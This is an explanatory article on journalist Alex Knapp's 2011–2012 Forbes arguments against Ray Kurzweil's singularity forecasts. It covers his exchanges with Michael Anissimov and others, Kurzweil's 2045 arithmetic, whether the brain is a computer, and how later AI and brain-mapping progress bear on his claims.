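# Alex Knapp's skepticism about the singularity and transhumanist forecasts of AI

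## Who Alex Knapp is and what he came to doubt

Alex Knapp is an American journalist and a senior editor at Forbes, where he covers health and science. In 2011 and 2012, on his Forbes blog Robot Overlords, he argued against the forecasts of the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil and of a small movement that expected machines to overtake human thought within a few decades. They called this the singularity, a predicted time when machine intelligence or accelerating technology changes human life beyond recognition. Kurzweil expects it around 2045. Knapp thought that human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can, was probably centuries away. He also thought that the brain is not a computer and that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had not come true.

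Most of the evidence for those Forbes columns comes from opponents and bystanders who quoted or summarised them. But the account of how Knapp reached his view is his own, and in it he says he started out holding the opposite view.

### Career and change of mind

Knapp earned a degree in biochemistry from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2001 and a law degree from the University of Kansas in 2004, according to the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group worried about technological threats to human survival. He worked as a patent lawyer before he wrote for a living. He told the psychologist Jonathan Wai (2012), in *How Do We Get Kids To Want To Be Einstein?*, that he had started blogging around the time he got to law school.

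One of his early outlets was the blog Heretical Ideas. No post from it on transhumanism or the singularity has been found, so his opinions from those years are known only from what he said about them later. In June 2005 he joined the political group blog Outside the Beltway, and according to its *Posts by Alex Knapp*, he wrote about 700 posts for it up to January 2013. Their topics included the Kentucky Senate race, the cost of immigration enforcement, and whether the site could build a better $500 computer than PC World.

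Alex Knapp joined Forbes in 2011, according to the Live Forever Club directory entry *Alex Knapp*. He was its social media editor and a staff writer, and he covered new research on his blog, Robot Overlords. Wai quotes his aim for the blog, which was to look behind press releases and make guesses about the future that "don't devolve into wishful thinking or fantasy". He has stayed at Forbes, where in September 2024 he started a weekly newsletter on the research behind the big technology stories of five years ahead, as Roush reported in *Forbes launching "Prototype" newsletter* (2024). Its announced subjects, which might also interest a transhumanist, include life-extending drugs, quantum computing and asteroid mining. By 2025 he was also running the Forbes Under 30 lists for science and healthcare.

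Knapp explained his change of mind in June 2011, in a comment under Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, a round-up of his ongoing quarrel with two defenders of the singularity. The page no longer shows commenters' names, but the replies address him as Alex and respond to what he wrote. He had become interested in the singularity at law school, where he wrote a paper on its legal implications and was "totally sold on Kurzweil". Then he read more, and the more he learned about neuroscience and programming, "the more ridiculous it seemed".

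Knapp finished law school in 2004, a year before Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues that the singularity will arrive in 2045. The forecasts he believed as a student must therefore have come from Kurzweil's earlier work, most likely *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Knapp later marked that book's predictions for 2009 as mostly wrong.

In the same comment he called the singularity "modern-day alchemy". Futurismic's blogger found the metaphor interesting because it implies a young science yet to emerge from early fumbling, though Knapp probably did not mean it so kindly. Knapp added that it would be "cool" to have human-level AI and that he would be rather surprised to get it, but he did not call it impossible.

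Further down the page, Knapp and Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, disagreed about how strong Knapp's claim was. Anissimov wrote that he got the feeling Knapp wanted AI to be impossible, or at least difficult. Knapp replied that wanting had nothing to do with it. He would also love to travel in a time-travelling phone box, but physical law most likely rules that out, and the promises of the singularity looked unlikely to him for the same sort of reason. Anissimov answered that Knapp had not invoked any physical law, only the fact that people barely understand the brain. That is a little unfair, because Knapp's column had also cited the physical limits on shrinking transistors. But Anissimov had the stronger argument about the comparison, since nothing Knapp cited rules out a thinking machine in the way he supposed physics rules out the phone box. Not knowing how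 the brain works is a reason to expect a long wait, and it becomes a weaker reason as people learn more or find a way round the problem.

### The ideas he doubted

The singularity is hard to argue about partly because the word has several meanings, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns at the start. The word combines two lines of thought, and Knapp doubted both.

The older one is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Riley Harris explains the mechanism in a summary of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. Someone builds an AI system that can improve itself. Each round of improvement makes it better at improving itself, and after many rounds it may be much smarter than the average person. The end point is superintelligence, a machine that far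 exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this in 1983 and again in a 1993 essay, where he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

A June 2011 essay at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, paraphrases Knapp's objection to the loop. He thought that even if an AI reached or passed the human level, its intelligence would be neither independent nor self-motivated, and not well-rounded enough to improve itself unaided. That would stop the process after the first round or so. In February 2012 he told Wai that computers can run an algorithm over a ton of data, but that creating the algorithm takes creativity and an artistic sense, which computers "are probably a long way from ever being good at". This supports the same objection, because a machine that cannot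 invent algorithms is in a poor position to redesign itself. His doubt can be tested because it concerns what machines can do, rather than what the singularity would mean.

Kurzweil bases his forecast of the singularity on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because each advance speeds the next. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil counts it as the fifth paradigm of computing and expects a sixth, three-dimensional molecular computing, to replace it. Knapp said that Moore's law was about to run out, but rejecting Kurzweil's argument also requires doubting that a successor will arrive in time.

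The historian Michael Bess gives some of the figures in *Appendix L*. At the pace of the year 2000, everything the twentieth century achieved would fit into twenty years; the process doubles again in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. Bess objects that no exponential growth lasts in practice, and that the reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. The arithmetic supports him, because if each interval were half the one before, 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to this meaning. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation in which nothing becomes infinite.

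Many of the same people also believed in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The most ambitious transhumanist proposal is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, usually by simulating their brain in detail (whole-brain emulation). Kurzweil's singularity is also largely transhumanist, because it would change people as much as machines. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and become, in effect, a billion times more intelligent. Knapp wrote a separate column against uploading.

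### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil makes two dated forecasts. The first is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. He has also made a broader claim for that date. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". The second forecast is the singularity, which he still expects by 2045. He used to say that intelligence would have multiplied a billionfold by then, but in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode he says "many millions fold".

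*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation from the book. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computing when he wrote, and he expected this to reach $10¹² by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each. Each year would therefore add at least 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity (his range goes up to 10²⁹), which would match his estimate of about 10²⁶ for all living human brains combined.

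He does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough. He waits until the mid-2040s, when $1,000 should buy 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all human brains together. With yearly spending held at $10¹², the sums come out like this:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
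| New capacity each year, computations per second | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| New capacity relative to all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil's forecast depends almost entirely on the first row. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years is a billionfold improvement, or thirty doublings at a rate of one every five months. At the two-year pace of Moore's law, the improvement over the same period would be about ninetyfold. Even if Moore's law continued forever, Kurzweil's date of 2045 would also require the pace of improvement to keep rising.

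AI Impacts has other complaints. It is unclear why a billion should be the threshold, or why machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform life profoundly. The figure might work as an upper bound, giving a date by which something disruptive should have happened. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of human brains, although this matters little if computers last only a few years. Finally, Kurzweil argues that machine intelligence will be better than biological intelligence because machines are accurate and can always run at peak capacity, but these advantages do not show that machines would be better overall.

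All of this concerns hardware, which Kurzweil agrees is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling in size about as often, and that researchers quickly turned such data into working models. He concluded that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially and would be ready when the hardware was.

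This is the weakest part of the argument, at least as it stood in 2005. The amount of data was doubling, but nobody had a measure of understanding that could be shown to double with it. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never expresses software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so readers cannot tell whether the software would arrive in time. Knapp's reading would also have led him to doubt this part, since he named neuroscience and programming as the subjects that changed his mind, and a plan to derive software from brain scans depends on both. A person could therefore agree with him while accepting every figure in the table.

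### The singularitarians of 2011

A singularitarian is someone who thinks the singularity is likely and works to bring it about or make it go well. Kurzweil applied the label to himself in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine that had profiled the movement, described it as "a loose school of thought". It added that some people were giddy at the prospect of a singularity, some were terrified, and many more dismissed it as hogwash or speculation.

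The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a centre for people who worried about how an intelligence explosion would turn out. Much of their work was on how to make sure that superintelligent machines would be friendly to people. World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), a post on a sceptical blog, said that the resulting papers often made little sense and that people probably didn't need to worry about clever computers raising an army. When the Wall Street Journal asked the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, in October 2012 whether AI would make people obsolete, his answer amounted to yes, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Humanity of Robots* (2012). He began from the premise that everything the human mind does is information processing. Knapp rejected this kind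 of view, which philosophers call the computational theory of mind and which treats thinking as a kind of computation that the brain carries out.

Mockers called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds." Even Futurismic's blogger, who claimed to be undecided, thought singularitarianism was starting to resemble a cult, and largely blamed followers who were far less rigorous than Anissimov and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Anissimov and Goertzel both responded to Knapp's first column on the singularity, published in June 2011.

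## Whether machines could reach human-level intelligence: the exchange of June 2011

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross began the dispute with a sceptical essay, Anissimov published a rebuttal, and Knapp then sided with Stross in a column.

### Stross's essay and Anissimov's rebuttal

Readers of Stross's novel *Accelerando* kept assuming that he believed in the singularity, so he explained his views in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011). Two of the arguments concerned mind uploading and the idea that people already live in a computer simulation, and the other, which started the quarrel, concerned AI. Stross argued that superintelligence would have to come through human-level AI, which he thought unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of the human body, he wrote, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. Much of it would be useless to a machine or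 to anyone who paid for one to do work. People building a machine would leave out sleep, laziness and "motivations of its own", because a user such as Stross would not want his self-driving car to argue with him about the destination.

He also expected ethical problems. Switching off a conscious program might be murder, and governments might restrict research on such programs as tightly as they restrict research on human embryos. He predicted helpful machines that sense what people need, but no intelligence explosion, fast or slow.

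Stross's argument is mostly about what people will want to build, and Anissimov replied that some people wanted exactly what Stross did not. The New Atlantis, whose blogger compared Anissimov's attitude to a Bond villain's, quotes him as saying, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." He added that if one country shut the work down, he and his colleagues would go to another. The reply may be alarming, but it answers Stross, whose argument fails if even one capable group wants a self-improving machine. A commenter under Stross's essay said he could name half a dozen people who would build one tomorrow, himself included.

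Anissimov was less fair when he called Stross one of the only non-religious thinkers to believe human-level AI impossible. Stross had written that he couldn't prove it impossible, but that the prospects weren't good. The economist Robin Hanson made a better objection in *Stross on Singularity* (2011). He found Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument", because we can infer little about when AI will appear or how fast it will improve from the fact that it would differ from people. Knapp, at least, gave a view on when it would appear.

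### Knapp's column and the replies

Knapp called his column "What's the Likelihood of the Singularity? Part One: Artificial Intelligence". Readers quoted long passages from it in the discussion that followed, so most of the argument survives in his own words.

Anissimov had suggested that AI researchers could work around the parts of human thought that nobody understands. Knapp called this "just magical thinking" in a passage that Futurismic reproduces. He argued that much of how people think is unknown, so nobody can yet measure the gap between human and machine intelligence, and the difference may not be one of degree. Apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots can all solve problems by logic, but Knapp thought their intelligence differed in kind from human intelligence. He recommended Temple Grandin's work on how differently animals and people perceive the same surroundings.

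He then listed what computers could not do in 2011. Chess programs were superior at tactics but "woefully deficient at strategy". IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, owed its win mainly to its speed on the buzzer. Computers were good at brute-force calculation and memory retrieval but much worse at recognising patterns, handling ambiguity and learning. Knapp expected Moore's law to end in about a decade and a half, and general-purpose quantum computers to arrive too late to help. Above all, scientists were only beginning to understand what intelligence is, and he expected that to hold AI back for centuries.

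Anissimov replied on his blog in "Responding to Alex Knapp at Forbes". He said that people had learned to fly without needing to copy a bird, and that Bayesian models, which treat thinking as weighing probabilities, already explained some of what the brain does. He also told Knapp and Stross to cheer on the effort instead of "making toasts to the eternal superiority of Homo sapiens sapiens".

Goertzel replied in the comments under Knapp's column. The sources consulted for this report do not quote those comments, but Futurismic describes them as a scolding and says a reader named Alexander Kruel pointed out apparent inconsistencies in them. According to IEET, Goertzel and Anissimov both held that human-level general intelligence need not work the way human intelligence does or arise the way it did.

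Knapp soon apologised for the phrase "magical thinking" but kept the argument behind it. In a later comment, included in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, he wrote that nobody knows the physical principles of general intelligence, so the likelihood of designing an artificial one "is pretty small".

### Building what nobody understands

The best-known reply to this compares AI with flight. Historical data show that the first aircraft could have been forecast correctly from the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic calls such a forecast presumptuous because evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds. Flight is only one case, but it is a good answer to anyone who takes the complexity of a natural example as proof that machines will take a long time to match it.

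The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the comparison is only partly true. The blog post *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022) quotes him as saying that birds influenced the Wright brothers in several ways, and that the study of flying animals still informs aircraft design, as with the winglets on jets. Knapp could have added that the Wrights measured lift in a wind tunnel before they flew, whereas in 2011 nobody had an equivalent quantity to measure for intelligence.

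Anissimov's candidate was Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence E should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence depends on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and how common the evidence is overall. The brain seems to follow this rule in some cases. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that when people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they rely more on whichever sense is more reliable at the time, in close to the ideal proportion.

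In a second reply to Knapp, which Futurismic quotes, Anissimov argued almost the opposite, that people are terrible at reasoning about probability. He said they treat a fatal plane crash as thousands of times more likely than it is, whereas an AI could obey probability theory from the start. Both claims can be true if the brain follows Bayes' rule in perception and breaks it in deliberate judgement, but then the rule explains only part of human intelligence. Knapp happily agreed that computers would get good at things people are bad at, and said he had been arguing that "THE WHOLE TIME".

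The most ambitious form of the Bayesian idea is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program consistent with what it has observed and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of these programs. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish running.

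One commenter thought Anissimov had missed the point. Nobody doubts that AI can differ from the brain, the commenter wrote, but a useful approximation of AIXI may be much harder to find than an understanding of human intelligence. The commenter argued that an abstract definition doesn't provide a working machine, just as the idea of a computer with infinite memory doesn't provide a supercomputer. Another reader replied that AIXI's prediction method has immense practical as well as theoretical significance.

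Engineers took neither route. They trained large artificial neural networks, which resemble brain cells only loosely, on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they still cannot fully explain how the results work. Knapp was therefore right that intelligence would remain poorly understood, but wrong that this would stop people from building a good deal of it. The physicist Michael Nielsen had already identified the weak step in this argument. His *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* put the probability of human-level AI between 0.1 and 0.9. He argued that putting it at 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computers, which nobody has. Knapp took his ignorance of the mechanism, which everyone shared, as a reason to give a late date, when it was a reason to give a wide range of dates.

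### Chess, *Jeopardy!* and learning

Knapp's claim about chess was already becoming outdated in 2011. Five years earlier, the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, had played six games against the program Deep Fritz, drawing four and losing two. The claim was fully outdated by 2017, when DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so brute force does not explain its wins. Grandmasters particularly admired its long-term sacrifices, the kind of strategy Knapp thought computers lacked. But he had also called chess programs "chess-solving machines" without general intelligence, and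 that is still a fair description.

Knapp was partly right about Watson. Its advantage on the buzzer helps explain how it beat two champions who often knew the answers too, but not how it found the answers, which was the new part. Knapp also noticed that Watson did worse as the questions became more abstract, which was a real weakness. Today's language models handle abstract and ambiguous questions well enough that this is no longer true of computers in general.

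Machines next became much better at pattern recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

Part of Knapp's point about learning still holds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. A model learns a vast amount during training, but it does not learn a job over several months as a new employee would.

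Mathematics is the clearest evidence against the idea that computers are smart only at calculation and retrieval. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that AI's advance in subjects where a computer can check the answers helped change his mind about when superintelligence might arrive. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Finding a proof takes invention as well as calculation, so the advance also counts against Knapp's claim to Wai that computers lacked creativity.

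This mix of strengths and weaknesses supports Knapp's view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. A system that is strong at mathematics but can't learn on the job like a trainee does not fit on a single scale from animal to human. But "human-level AI" usually refers to the work a machine can do, so a machine could reach that level and still think very differently from a person.

### The end of Moore's law

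Knapp's decade and a half ended in 2026. Stross, who shared his view, explained in the comments under his essay that chipmakers were already making signal paths only a few atoms wide. Once they could not shrink the parts further, they could stack them in layers, but he expected heat to build up and each layer to cost at least as much as the last, so computing would stop getting cheaper.

Knapp's argument about physical limits was a fairly good forecast about transistors. Manufacturers still fit more of them on a chip, but more slowly and at greater expense than before. The argument was a poor guide to AI, though, because AI depends on how much computing people can buy in total and how well they use it, and transistor density is only one influence on either. Knapp left out that companies can buy more chips and that better software gets more out of each one.

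### Whether AI could improve itself

Knapp doubted that human-level AI, if it arrived, would lead to an intelligence explosion, because he thought it would lack the motivation and breadth to improve itself. According to Kyle Munkittrick's essay for IEET, Knapp saw computers as partners, as in the Advanced Chess that Garry Kasparov promoted, where a person and a program play as a team.

The point about motivation is the weakest part of this argument. A feedback loop needs someone to want better AI, but that can be the company that runs the machines, as Anissimov's reply to Stross implied. Breadth is a more serious objection, and Hanson published a version of it on the same day as Stross's essay. In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson (2011) imagined a man who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself, then improves the theory, and ends up ruling the world. The story is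 silly because "better" does not name one thing that a theory could be about. Hanson thought people used "intelligence" just as vaguely, for many separate abilities. Making something broadly smarter means improving most of those abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allowed an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and a person gets better at everything at once.

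Language models are awkward for Hanson's argument, because more data and computing power improved their programming, mathematics and conversation at the same time. He could reply that a shortage of computing power was the handicap, and that nobody has found the grand theory. That seems right, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2011, because rapid and broad improvement did not need such a theory.

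A loop of AI improvements could still slow to a halt. Suppose that each improvement doubles an AI's ability to do research. The process then speeds up if the next improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

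METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates largely because of this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be so good at AI research that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

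Lifland and colleagues' confidence depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. They have not determined why the model was wrong, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. Still, several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

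Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

AI already helps to improve AI, which Knapp did not expect, but people still direct the work, and nobody knows whether AI could keep improving itself without them. He may yet be right to doubt an intelligence explosion. His forecast that human-level AI would take centuries looks much less likely to be right, since even Erdil's date of 2040 is only 29 years after the column.

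## Whether the brain is a computer that could be copied

Knapp also doubted that engineers who cannot design a mind could copy one instead. His May 2012 Forbes column, "Why Your Brain Isn't A Computer", responded to *How will we build an artificial human brain?*, an io9 primer by the futurist George Dvorsky. Durusau (2012) reproduced the column's opening under the same title, and the mathematician Elwes (2012) quoted and criticised other parts in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*.

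### Dvorsky's argument and Knapp's objection

Dvorsky described two routes to an artificial brain. Goertzel wanted to find the algorithms of intelligence, program them into a "baby-like" AI and raise it in a virtual world. Others preferred whole-brain emulation. Dvorsky thought that both routes depend on the same argument:

1. Brain activity is a function that the brain physically computes.
2. A Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute.
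3. An ordinary computer can do what a Turing machine does, as long as it has enough memory.
4. A computer could therefore compute brain activity, and because minds are what brains do, it could have a mind.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Dvorsky took his claim about physical systems from the Church-Turing thesis, but the thesis is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, it concerns "effective" methods, meaning procedures that someone could follow mechanically, such as long division. Elwes defends the wider claim by pointing out that neural networks, cellular automata and even quantum computers compute nothing that a Turing machine can't, although quantum computers may be quicker. This is good evidence about computers but weaker evidence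 about brains, because Knapp was asking whether the brain is a computer at all.

Dvorsky added that readers who see something "mystical or vital" in human thought probably won't have much faith in either route. Knapp called this a false dichotomy. He described the computational theory of mind as the view that the brain takes in information, runs algorithms on it and produces a mental state or an action, with the mind as software and the brain as hardware. A person can reject that theory and still think the brain is entirely physical. Knapp's own reasons for rejecting it were physical. Elwes quotes him as saying that "the brain itself isn't structured like a Turing machine" and that electrochemical circuits work differently from electric ones. He also thought the division between software and hardware doesn't apply to the brain.

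Knapp was right about the choice he quoted, but Dvorsky offered another in his next sentence. He allowed that intelligence might have some unique property that computers cannot reproduce, and said that anyone who thinks so has to explain what it is. That demand is fair, but he then said that any informational process is computational, which assumes the point in dispute.

Elwes tried to list every way the mind could fail to be computable. It could need a metaphysical ingredient, be a "hypercomputer" that can do what no Turing machine can, or depend on randomness. He thought a computable mind was most likely, followed by one that depends on randomness. Randomness would not help Knapp's argument much, because a program can include a source of random numbers. The copy would then make different choices from the original, but the original might also choose differently if it could live the same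 day twice.

The mathematical physicist John Baez raised a better objection in the comments. Physical quantities vary continuously, so no finite string of symbols can describe a brain exactly. A computer could still approximate one, and Baez had shown as a student that the basic quantum equation for charged particles is computable in this sense. But tracking every particle in a brain is hopeless in practice, so a simulation would have to be far coarser. Nobody knows how coarse it could be and still act like a brain. Elwes himself compared talk of reverse-engineering the brain to a toddler planning a manned expedition to Mars.

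### Three claims about brains and computers

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one.

| Claim | What would make it true | Effect of Knapp's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The brain works like a digital computer | It runs stored programs, with software separate from hardware | Strong |
| The brain computes | It processes information by rules, on any kind of machinery | Strong only if computing requires separate software |
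| A computer could simulate the brain | A program could reproduce the brain's activity closely enough | None |

Forecasters simulate the weather every day, although the atmosphere is not a computer. Large computers could likewise simulate a brain even if it works nothing like a computer. The differences Knapp describes between brain circuits and computer circuits may make this harder, but they don't rule it out.

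The philosopher John Searle famously argued that simulating a brain need not produce thought, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. If thinking is more like adding, a good enough simulation of a brain would think, and if it is more like rain, the simulation would only behave as though it did. Whether the brain computes therefore matters much more to someone who hopes to live on in a machine than to someone who only wants the machine to do their job.

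In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) defended the claim that the brain computes. He admitted that the brain is not a Macintosh and may have no operating system, and that science has a poor record with such comparisons, since Descartes likened the brain to a hydraulic pump and Freud to a steam engine. But he found the standard objections weak. Modern computers also do many things in parallel, as brains do, and although brains may be partly analogue, so were most early computers. Computers lack emotions, but the brain regions that regulate emotion also seem to turn inputs into outputs, like the rest of the brain.

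Marcus suggested that the brain might resemble a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that can work at the same time. Engineers can configure each block separately, one to do arithmetic and another to look things up. Knapp's distinction between software and hardware seems less important for such a chip, because its program is largely the way its blocks are configured.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "computer" means a desktop machine. But it works partly by broadening the word's meaning, and Marcus himself says that the question is partly one of definition. Colombo and Piccinini point out in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that the theory has many versions, some more plausible than others. Knapp attacked one of the less plausible versions, and Marcus defended a broader one that Knapp might have accepted.

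### The galactic empire

Knapp had already written a column against mind uploading in June 2011. The only source found for it is a hostile paraphrase by Anissimov in the comments at Futurismic. According to Anissimov, Knapp predicted that a galactic empire would rise and fall before anyone simulated the human brain.

Further down the page, Anissimov turned the empire into a figure of over a million years, assuming that ships would spread from star to star at about a tenth of the speed of light. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the sum is:

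100,000 light years ÷ 0.1 light years per year = 1,000,000 years

Stops along the way would add to the travel time. The arithmetic is fine, but Knapp was probably joking. Galactic empires belong to science fiction, where ships usually travel faster than light and don't need a million years. Anissimov had himself called Knapp's remark "pretty hyperbolic" a few comments earlier. Anissimov also treated it as a forecast for AI in general, although by his own account it was about simulating the human brain. We can safely conclude only that Knapp thought a simulated brain was a very long way off.

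The paraphrase does not include his reasons for thinking so. The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis gave hers in an essay that Futurismic excerpted on the same page. She wrote that large parts of the brain interpret signals from the body, and that without those signals the brain can misjudge things to the point of hallucination, as in phantom limb pain. She thought consciousness in a machine was possible, but claimed that an upload would not be a continuation of the same person.

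There is no reliable account of what Knapp thought of *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil's November 2012 book about the brain.

### Copying without understanding

Knapp began his 2012 column with Emerson Pugh's remark that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. The usual reply is that people could copy the brain without understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made this reply to Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had argued that the brain's complexity would hold AI back. Cannon wrote that a scanner can record a system nobody understands, and that the resolution of brain scans was rising exponentially. In Cannon's view, a sufficiently detailed model would think unless there is "something magical about carbon".

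Dvorsky's version was more careful. He wrote that the builders would need low-level information about the brain and the local rules for how its state changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand the whole. He credited Oxford researchers, probably Sandberg and Bostrom in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

The argument is sound but incomplete. A person can copy out a book in a language they can't read, but they must be able to tell the letters from the stains. Nobody yet knows which features of the brain a copy would have to preserve. Allen had also said that a scan must capture how the brain functions as well as how it is arranged. Cannon responded by pointing to progress in functional MRI, but this was a poor example because functional MRI follows blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons.

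Even a neuroscientist who defended uploading in Skeptic, calling it technically achievable in the long term, did not argue that it would happen within the next few decades.

### What scientists have mapped and simulated

In 2012 the evidence favoured Knapp. A comment under Conscious Entities' *Spaun* (2012) quotes an article from that year about the roundworm *C. elegans*. For more than twenty-five years scientists had known how its 302 neurons connect, but at least half a dozen attempts to simulate its nervous system accurately had failed.

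They have since made a good deal of progress, mostly with small animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed five species:

| | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half | Some basic behaviours, with a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with some feeding and grooming circuits predicted correctly |
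| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million, or 1 per cent | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Human-scale networks of simplified neurons, as a test of hardware |

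The fly maps have improved in 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, present a map of a male's brain and central nervous system. Another map, which *Nature* published in June, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, earlier maps left this out. This map is a step towards meeting Andreadis's objection, at least for flies.

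Mapping has also become much cheaper, largely because AI now traces most of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

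Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. A single modern chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, although it would need several times more memory. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand the brain by the time the hardware was ready, but for the mouse, the hardware has come first.

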